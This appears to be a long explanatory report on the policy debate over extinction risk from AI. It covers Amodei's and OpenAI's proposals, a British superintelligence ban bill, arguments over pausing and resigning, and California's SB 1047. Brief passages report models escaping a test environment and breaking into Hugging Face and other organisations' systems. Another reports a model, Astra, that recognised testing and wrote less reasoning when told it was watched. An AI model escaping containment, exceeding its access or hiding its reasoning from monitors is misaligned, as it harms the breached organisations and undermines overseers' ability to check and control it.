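4. A speed limit on self-improvement. This is the waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend it substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety and security.
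5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would set levels of capability and the safety and security standards that go with each. It could block the training or use of a model that reached a level without meeting the standards.

Under the testing principle, a regulator can block a model only if it finds that the model poses an unacceptable risk. Under the pacing principle, it can block a model that has reached a certain level if the developer lacks the safeguards required there, even if no test has found anything wrong. Amodei prefers the pacing principle to a cap on computing power because a cap would hold back careful and careless companies alike, whereas a safety standard lets a company move faster if it becomes safer.

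These halts also end differently. The waiting period expires unless the agency extends it, while a block under the pacing principle lasts until the developer meets the standard. Neither requires a scientific consensus or a change in public opinion to end.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually go further. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

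Amodei leaves important details to others. Legislators would have to define "significantly more capable", since a company could otherwise call each new model a modest update and never have to wait. The agency would also need skilled staff to decide when some of the world's richest companies may train their products. According to Hot Air, Amodei has in mind the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body. It has very little money for that work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

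Amodei paired the principles with voluntary measures. Besides its 14-day trial of the waiting period, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It said it would delay further if the improvements weren't good enough by then. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

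thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to a pause those states joined. Hassabis has more or less answered that question. Amodei has said only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI proposes limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They suggest two principles for shared standards for AI developers. First, developers should limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

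They also propose a way of measuring capability. Perplexity, which they describe as their closest approximation to a model's IQ, measures how well a language model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and, just before each one appears, had given it a probability pᵢ. Its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

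This is an attempt to supply a way to tell when one model is much more capable than another, which Amodei's waiting period lacks. A rule based on it would require companies to use a common test that no model had seen in training, because scores depend on the passage and on how a model splits text into tokens. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, and that can change little while the model becomes more dangerous because its developer has given it better tools or trained it to pursue long tasks. Altman and Brockman do say that other evaluations should be used alongside it.

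They give no figure for any threshold and don't name a regulator. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They say "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how society would do so.

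For now, OpenAI is offering disclosure. It decided to publish the perplexity of its models over time, although competitors could learn from it, and said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage. In an accompanying post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that this was not a natural position for him.

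### A British call for a ban

In December 2024 the campaign group ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement. The signatories recognised the risk of extinction, described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but did not ask for a ban. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that recommends giving the group more money, reports that about three full-time staff gathered 125 signatures from several parties in sixteen months. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith as leaders of the campaign.

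On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that day that American legislators were seeking a ban too. Three days later, the day before Amodei's September essay, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included Goldsmith, Labour's John McDonnell, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, along with 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

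The bill's threshold differs from the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. People usually define superintelligence by comparing it with human minds, but the bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines it by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities so far as to seriously damage British security. An AI system that was superb at hacking might therefore qualify even if it was mediocre at everything else, and brilliance at mathematics might not be enough. The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that somebody could use to build such a system.

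Defining the danger this way makes it a matter for security ministries. The Jakarta Post considers that shift more important than whether Parliament passes the ban, because governments will accept economic costs for national security that they wouldn't accept for technology policy.

The government refused, saying that the bill was not the right approach. But on 30 November, the day on which both company heads published their proposals, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

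- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The signatories got the forum they had asked for, but the demand to be put before it was much softer than theirs. It is unclear whether their letter had any influence. Burnham had also just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, the AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, and attackers using AI tools had recently disrupted the department that pays British benefits.

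### Did the demands become more specific?

The table compares the main documents by the parts that a policy position needs.

| Document | Who must act | Action | What it covers | How a halt ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs | Stop training | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months at the earliest | Governments, if labs refuse |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | None | AI that could cause extinction | No halt proposed | Nobody |
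| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit development | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
| British letter, September 2026 | The prime minister | Back a ban and seek an international agreement | Systems able to defeat human authorities | No end date | The British state, under the bill |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies and democratic governments | Admit evaluators, slow development, coordinate with China | Frontier AI | When safety work has caught up | Governments, with industry |
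| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies | Follow five principles | Models at or near the frontier | After 60 to 90 days, or when the developer meets the standard | A federal agency |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI developers | Accept limits on capability | Thresholds based partly on perplexity, without figures | When the developer demonstrates its safeguards | Nobody named |

The demands did not become steadily more specific. The earliest document in the table has an entry in every column, and the next has almost none. Amodei's September essay was vaguer about enforcement than the proposal his company published in June. Altman and Brockman were vaguer about who should be in charge in 2026 than in 2023, when they suggested an international agency.

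Individual organisations look more consistent than the community as a whole. ControlAI went from a statement of concern with a general call for regulation to a bill with a legal definition. Anthropic went from disclosure to testing, then to a slogan about pace, and then, after a draft bill that left pace out, to a waiting period measured in days. The Future of Life Institute became less specific about timing, moving from six months to an indefinite ban, but clearer about what would end it. Some of the shifts between the table's seven rows therefore come from switching between groups that wanted different things all along, rather than from a single movement changing its mind.

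Vaguer positions also attracted some people who didn't back more specific ones. Altman and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement but not the pause letter. In Britain, 125 parliamentarians backed binding regulation and just over 70 backed a ban. The British comparison is rough because ControlAI spent sixteen months collecting the longer list, and some people missing from the shorter one may never have been asked. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported the broader campaign, so support doesn't seem to have collapsed before the ban letter.

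The demands often came soon after major news, though the timing alone doesn't show that the news prompted them. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4. Anthropic's June proposal followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Amodei cited as a reason. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations. Sobel's bill followed in September, around the same time as the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who said there was a strong chance that everyone could die. The November proposals came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading and shortly before Democrats were due to take over Congress.

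Amodei's remark about Mythos is direct evidence that an event changed a demand, or at least that he wanted people to think so. Most of the other links rest on timing alone, which is weak evidence for 2026 because incidents were so frequent that almost any document would have followed one closely. In Britain, the demand for a ban predated the Hugging Face attack. ControlAI began recruiting parliamentarians more than a year and a half before the attack, and a Labour signatory of the October 2025 statement was already asking for a ban in law that December. The attack may still have affected when Sobel brought his bill and how many colleagues would put their names to it.

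## What do people who share that worry disagree about?

People who take extinction from AI seriously disagree about how likely it is and what to do about it. Differences in their risk estimates explain less of their disagreement about policy than one might expect. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, also puts the risk of doom at 25%, in an exchange reproduced by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause lasting decades, while Amodei thinks a pause would be undesirable.

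### Estimates of the danger

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, but individual answers ranged from almost zero to near certainty.

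Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed a much broader group in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and most did not specialise in safety. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

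Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their views differ so much. In the results, published in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

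A respondent's risk estimate in one of these surveys isn't enough to predict what they want from a government, which also depends on whether they expect a campaign for a halt to succeed. Someone who puts the risk at only 5% may still want to halt development because they find a 5% chance of killing everyone intolerable.

### A ban, a pause, pacing or audits

MIRI wants the strictest policy. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers would have to get a superintelligence's goals almost exactly right on the first try, because one with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct the mistake. If he is right, a rule that lets companies continue after passing some tests only delays the disaster. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, which would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations.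 That limit is a tenth of the training compute at which Anthropic's June 2026 framework would begin to apply.

A ban like this is hard to sustain because, as training methods improve, a fixed limit on computing lets developers build more capable models each year. MIRI's researchers would therefore restrict some AI research as well. This would make the ban harder to evade, but governments would have to police what scientists study.

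Supporters of an international pause often want the same thing in the short term but can disagree about when the pause should end. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses "Plan A" to mean a global pause that would hopefully last decades. People would use the time to solve alignment, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai also wants a pause of several decades, but mainly because of problems other than AI taking over. For example, he thinks that treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, and that AI may naturally concentrate power. If engineers solved alignment next year, someone who feared only a takeover could agree to end the pause, but Dai probably would not.

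Opponents of a pause often object that a country that stopped would hand the lead to its rivals. A pause doesn't have to be unilateral, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* explains, but Alexander complained in *Every Debate on Pausing AI* (March 2026) that the public argument had hardly got past this objection. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is harder to dismiss. Countries would need some way to check on each other, and Alexander himself lists verification technology among the things that Plan A's supporters still have to prepare. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi discusses the AI Futures Project's detailed version of the plan at length and sympathetically, but doesn't endorse it because he thinks too many problems remain.

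Pacing needs less cooperation, since one legislature could impose it on the companies it governs. Supporters of pacing argue that a law is necessary because no company wants to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI amended its safety framework so that it could weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

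People who favour a pause reply that pacing gains too little time. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days for Amodei's waiting period supports this view. But even a short delay might be useful if it came late, when nearly superintelligent systems could help safety researchers.

Other people would start by requiring companies to disclose information and undergo audits. They argue that nobody yet knows which limits are necessary, and that regulators will write better ones if they know what the companies are doing. These requirements also appeal to people who don't expect extinction.

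This approach relies on tests that work. According to Rodriguez, researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell around half the time that they were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An audit law might have made the testers' doubts public, but without a power to block the release, it would have changed little else.

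### Whether to stop when others won't

Alexander coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a strategy he opposes. He attributes three claims to its supporters:

- AI companies that take alignment seriously have a duty to stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
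- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander's objection concerns what happens if Plan A fails. Under the fallback, which he calls Plan C, if the most safety-minded companies were six months ahead of everyone else, they would agree among themselves to pause when their AI was on the brink of superintelligence and spend the six months on alignment research. They would then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned, just before a less careful company catches up. He admits that this is dangerous, but he can't think of much that would be better if governments have failed to agree on a pause.

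Plan C works only if careful companies are in the lead, employ good alignment researchers and stop when the time comes. If those companies had shut down years earlier, or their most worried staff had left, a careless company would be in the lead. Alexander therefore thinks SURA's supporters would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or for none. Before about 2023, he says, people in AI safety mostly prepared for Plan C because a global pause seemed very unlikely. ChatGPT made a pause more plausible, and he supports the extra work on it, but he thinks newer members of the community have forgotten why anyone wanted a fallback plan.

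A little algebra shows how much depends on the fallback's prospects. Let a be the chance of a global pause without the campaign, and d the amount by which the campaign raises it. Let A be humanity's chance of survival with a global pause, and C its chance with Plan C. The campaign improves the overall odds only if it lowers C by less than

d(A − C) / (1 − a − d)

Suppose that a is 20%, d is 5 percentage points and A is 95%. If C is 70%, the overall risk without the campaign is 25%, the same as Alexander's estimate, and the campaign does harm if it lowers C by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If C is only 10%, the campaign can lower it by 5.7 points, more than half of C, before it does harm, so someone who thinks Plan C is almost hopeless has little reason to protect it.

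Zvi replied two days after Alexander's post appeared. He accepts more of the argument than his tone suggests, and he says Alexander's strongest point is that many of humanity's chances lie in the fallback. The table compares their views, using Zvi's summary of Alexander's premises.

| Premise | Alexander | Zvi |
|---|---|---|
| A global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen | Agrees | Agrees, given how uncertain things are |
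| Calls to stop unilaterally damage the fallback | Agrees | Only if taken to extremes; reasonable ones probably help it |
| Alignment could succeed under the fallback | Probably, if it goes well | Very unsure |
| Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself | Disputes it | Broadly agrees, though he isn't a strict believer in moral rules |
| Public resignations help the campaign for a pause | Little or not at all | Obviously |
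| Most of the community already supports SURA | Agrees | Denies it |

The second row matters most. Zvi concedes that the fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped. But a campaigner usually makes only a small difference, and Zvi doesn't think it's obvious whether a small difference would help or hurt the fallback. A campaign that fails to close a company might still frighten its managers into spending more on safety. In that case d is positive, C rises, and there is no trade-off.

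Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disputes how likely the fallback is to work. In the exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander gives a really good version of it at least a 90% chance of working. He started from his overall risk estimate of 25% and guessed that the risk in such favourable conditions would be a little less than half that. Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. He also objects to a strategy in which Alexander and his friends stake everything on machines they build unilaterally.

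Habryka thinks that, as another fallback, a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the small fraction of cases where the American government was convinced of the danger and the Chinese government was not.

Both estimates of C depend on forecasts that nobody can check yet. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander assumed that for about a year, AI would make advances equivalent to a new GPT generation every few months, before such advances started to take days. If they took days from the start, companies would have no time to use their lead. The plan also requires AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, reports that some people give this a solid chance of working, with perhaps a 10% risk of killing everyone, while others consider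 it close to suicidal.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if others don't follow. The company would stop its capabilities research and move those staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

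Irving also disagrees that a company would find it easier to promise to pause on the condition that others pause too. A company that makes this promise must later decide, from ambiguous evidence, whether its competitors have really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His pause would probably shorten the fallback's lead by only a few weeks or months, so Alexander's objection to an unconditional stop is much weaker against it.

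In March 2026, protesters outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco made the milder demand of a mutual promise, asking each company to stop if all the others did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that they left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had already agreed in principle, while Anthropic had shown interest without making a commitment. Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

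The moral objection to Plan C applies however likely the plan is to succeed. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and has long admired Alexander, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to crude American talk of winning the race. In both cases, people decide that they are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous technology first. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's essays, that people should use methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. If every company that considered itself careful followed Plan C, they would all race to build the technology.

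According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answered that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree. But Plan C requires them to stay ahead until they agree, and Buterin's complaint is about that period.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) contrasts the race to build superintelligence with an ordinary arms race, in which the winner gains at the loser's expense. If whoever builds superintelligence first dies along with everyone else, each side should stop, whatever the other does. A careful side has a reason to race only if its care would make the result much safer, and Habryka doubts that it would.

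### Working at an AI company

The dispute over SURA is personal for people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that he left Anthropic accusing both employers of irresponsibility and the whole industry of putting people's lives at stake. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

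The argument for staying at an AI company is mostly the argument for Plan C. Alexander observes that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about their budgets. An employee can argue for a bigger share. Somebody also has to insist that the company stop when it reaches the brink. If everyone who worries about extinction has left by then, people without that worry will decide whether to stop.

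Those who favour resignation doubt that worried employees have so much influence. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, accuses Anthropic of attracting idealistic staff while lobbying against regulation. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he urges employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and to ask whether the company's actions fit the goals they think it has. These are one critic's allegations, and Anthropic's support for binding rules in 2026 counts against any claim that it opposes regulation altogether. His question is still fair, and employees' salaries and shares give them a reason to answer it in the company's favour.

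Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If he is right, it isn't enough for employees to take extinction seriously, because some of them may not regard it as the worst outcome. It is hard to know how many hold this view.

People also disagree about whether working on safety at an AI company is different from working to make its models more capable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, publicly complaining that products had taken priority over safety, then joined Anthropic to do similar work. A supporter of SURA would say that his work still helps a company build dangerous AI. Alexander compares employees with people who use AI models. Zvi finds this comparison appalling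 because one person's subscription contributes far less than a career spent building the models. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, agrees that the money is negligible and suspects that people who refuse to pay for ChatGPT mainly care about the signal they send.

Zvi thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, and Coxon's case gives this view some support. Zvi reported from a conference called The Curve that by October, people in Washington were quickly starting to pay more attention and the companies were speaking more openly. But he credits this to several events, including the Hugging Face attack, so it's impossible to isolate the effect of one resignation. Sharma and Monalisa also think Coxon was harder to dismiss because researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his concern, so his resignation might have had less effect if they had left too.

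Someone who plans to leave a company and speak out has to be free to do so. In a statement quoted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that criticism had never put anyone's vested shares at risk, but admitted that it used to include non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default and said it was removing them.

People who stay at AI companies aren't necessarily content with them. Madison Mills of Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints a later Axios article, adds that Amodei confirmed some of this.

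### Too much regulation

Advocates of strict rules often treat excessive regulation as a minor danger, because legislators can repeal a bad law but nobody can reverse extinction. People who take both dangers seriously point out that laws can be hard to repeal. Existential risk also covers more than extinction. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one kind of existential catastrophe, and a ban that never ended might cause it.

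Delay also has a downside for people alive today. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now living unless someone finds a cure. On that view, even a fairly high risk could be worth taking, though Bostrom still saw value in a short pause near the end of development. The calculation considers only existing people. A long delay is easier to justify for anyone who gives much weight to future generations, because a few decades matter little compared with the whole human future.

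A more common worry is that safety rules will give a few organisations too much power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research is allowed. Dai also fears concentrated power, but treats it as a reason for a long pause. A ban on all frontier research would answer Konwinski's objection that only a few companies may do it, but would shift power from them to the governments enforcing the ban.

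David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. According to Ya Libnan, he argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the makers of many small models cannot. Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, which addresses much of that objection. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers to protect competition leaves that danger unaddressed, while including them strengthens Sacks's argument.

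Vitalik describes two schools of thought that help explain the disagreement. People in the first expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution and want to stop a small group in one country from controlling it. People in the second think superintelligence capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away. Someone unsure which school is right has to worry about being wrong either way, so they are likely to favor rules that apply only above some level of capability, or that expire unless legislators renew them. Someone sure of imminent extinction would see an expiry date as a weakness in the law.

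### Saying everything

Some advocates believe only a ban would be enough but ask officials for audits, because they think audits are all they can get. Others consider this a mistake or even a kind of dishonesty.

Bensinger, one of the critics, objects to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work, who choose their words for strategic effect instead of saying what they think. He later clarified that he wasn't condemning the whole movement. He thinks its net effect on AI risk is probably positive, though he is highly uncertain. He especially criticized Anthropic and the entanglements of Open Philanthropy, a large funder.

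The case for candour is partly practical. An official who hears only about audits can't know that the person asking for them expects everyone to die, and may trade the audits away for something that seems more urgent. If the official learns the truth later, the advocate loses credibility. In Britain, 125 parliamentarians signed a statement that mentioned extinction, so frank talk evidently doesn't put everyone off, though it is unclear how many others declined because of it.

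The case for restraint begins with the fact that advocates who know listeners will remember only one sentence have a legitimate reason to choose it carefully. In his 2023 *Time* essay, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His defenders say he was describing how states would enforce an international treaty, but many readers thought he was advocating violence. Zvi expected Plan A to be misunderstood in a similar way, because most people would reduce it to a few sentences without reading it.

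Restraint is also honest when an advocate is unsure. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a ban is necessary can support audits without hiding their views, and would mislead people by arguing for a ban as confidently as Yudkowsky does.

Samin makes the more serious charge that Anthropic's Jack Clark discusses alignment in public while the company, in private meetings with officials, describes existential risk much as OpenAI's lobbyists do. Outsiders can't check this without records of the meetings. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, raised a similar suspicion because it left out pacing and was weaker than a rival bill before Congress. Zvi, in *AI #191*, thought the company's first explanations made things worse and Amodei's later response was better.

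Ngo believes that much of this disagreement is about culture. He asks campaigners to consider how they affect the community's habits of thought, though he would also like AI development to slow down and isn't asking anyone to stop advocating a pause. He thinks a movement could adopt the right policy and still damage its members' ability to notice when they are wrong.

### Counting the sides

Surveys provide less evidence about these disputes than about the size of the risk. Grace and her colleagues asked the 2,778 researchers in their survey what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% preferred the current speed. Most also thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. A large minority saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, but there was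 no majority for slowing down. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the events that have shaped the current debate, and "slower" could mean anything from a slight slowdown to a near halt.

In the spring of 2023, Jonas Schuett and his colleagues surveyed people closer to the policy debate. They sent 50 statements about good practice at AI companies to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each of several statements, including that companies should assess risks before deployment and allow outside audits. That agreement is impressive, though the group was small and hand-picked. But the statements concerned what companies should do, so a respondent who thought audits were sufficient would have given the same answer as one who wanted audits while the world negotiated a ban.

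Interviews are better at bringing out such differences. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety specialists what mistakes the movement had made. Some said it had supported the leading AI companies, and others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Some thought it had neglected policy altogether or put people off with strange and extreme views. The sample is too small to establish how common these opinions are.

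Nobody has a membership list of people who worry about extinction from AI, so researchers can't draw a random sample of them. A survey of one forum or conference would miss those who avoid it. Alexander and Zvi can therefore disagree about whether SURA is the majority view in their community, and neither can prove the other wrong. On LessWrong, Alexander's attack on SURA had 515 points and Irving's reply had 438, but these scores don't settle the question because the forum gives some members' votes more weight and the same reader can vote for both.

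A survey of company staff would be easier because employers know who works for them. Mills's report refers to "many" employees who think their companies' strongest models are unsafe to release, which could mean a few dozen people or most of a research department.

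## What happened when their positions became bills?

California was the first American state to come close to enacting a law written mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, nine months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Three groups sponsored it, which in California usually means helping to write a bill and campaigning for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the organisation that published the statement. Economic Security California Action works on economic power and inequality, and Encode Justice was a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. They agreed on the bill without having to agree on their reasons, much as Sunstein described.

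### What SB 1047 first required

The March 2024 version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much computation (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The threshold was ten times the one Anthropic proposed two years later.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities. These included making it much easier to create a biological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, enabling cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and autonomously committing crimes that did as much damage. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule these capabilities out, it needed strong security, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down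 completely. It also couldn't train the model, or later release it, while an unreasonable risk remained.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review developers' annual certificates. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to verify their customers' identities. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or 30% for a repeat violation. If there was actual harm or an imminent threat, a court could order the developer to delete the model.

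SB 1047 was therefore a full policy position, but it was much less restrictive than the pause letter's proposal, since a careful developer could still train a model of any size. People who thought nobody could make superintelligence safe could support the bill only as a first step.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill covered only models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. This reassured start-ups, but it left out cheaper models that performed just as well. The committee also proposed tightening the bill by removing the exemption for developers who had judged their own models safe and adding outside audits from 2028. Its staff called the bill's duties the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and quoted current and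 former AI company employees who had warned of human extinction.

### What Wiener gave up

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that his bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before, so he and the bill's sponsors had publicly agreed about the danger. Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the statement, endorsed the bill.

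Anthropic took a position in between. In July, it told legislators that it did not support the bill as written but would if they made all its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to make developers publish a safety plan without dictating the plan's contents. The state would step in before a disaster only if a company lied about its plan, ignored it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a poor plan would count against the developer in court. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions worked. When the company first applied its own plan to a product, it found the plan full of ambiguities.

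Anthropic thought this approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in and face the consequences if they were wrong. But while the prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful about a $500 million cyberattack, it does much less to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Anthropic and the bill's sponsors agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe but disagreed about whether the state should intervene before one happened.

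On 15 August Wiener accepted many of the requests. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The table combines his account with Anthropic's letter. ("Fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on new data.)

| Provision | Before August | After August | Whose objection it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Anthropic and others worried about bureaucracy |
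| False certificates | Perjury | No new criminal liability | Anthropic and others worried about prosecution |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic and others worried about premature enforcement |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Developers who said they couldn't foresee every harm |
| Fine-tuning | A computing threshold that officials could change | No duties below $10 million of computing | Open-source developers |
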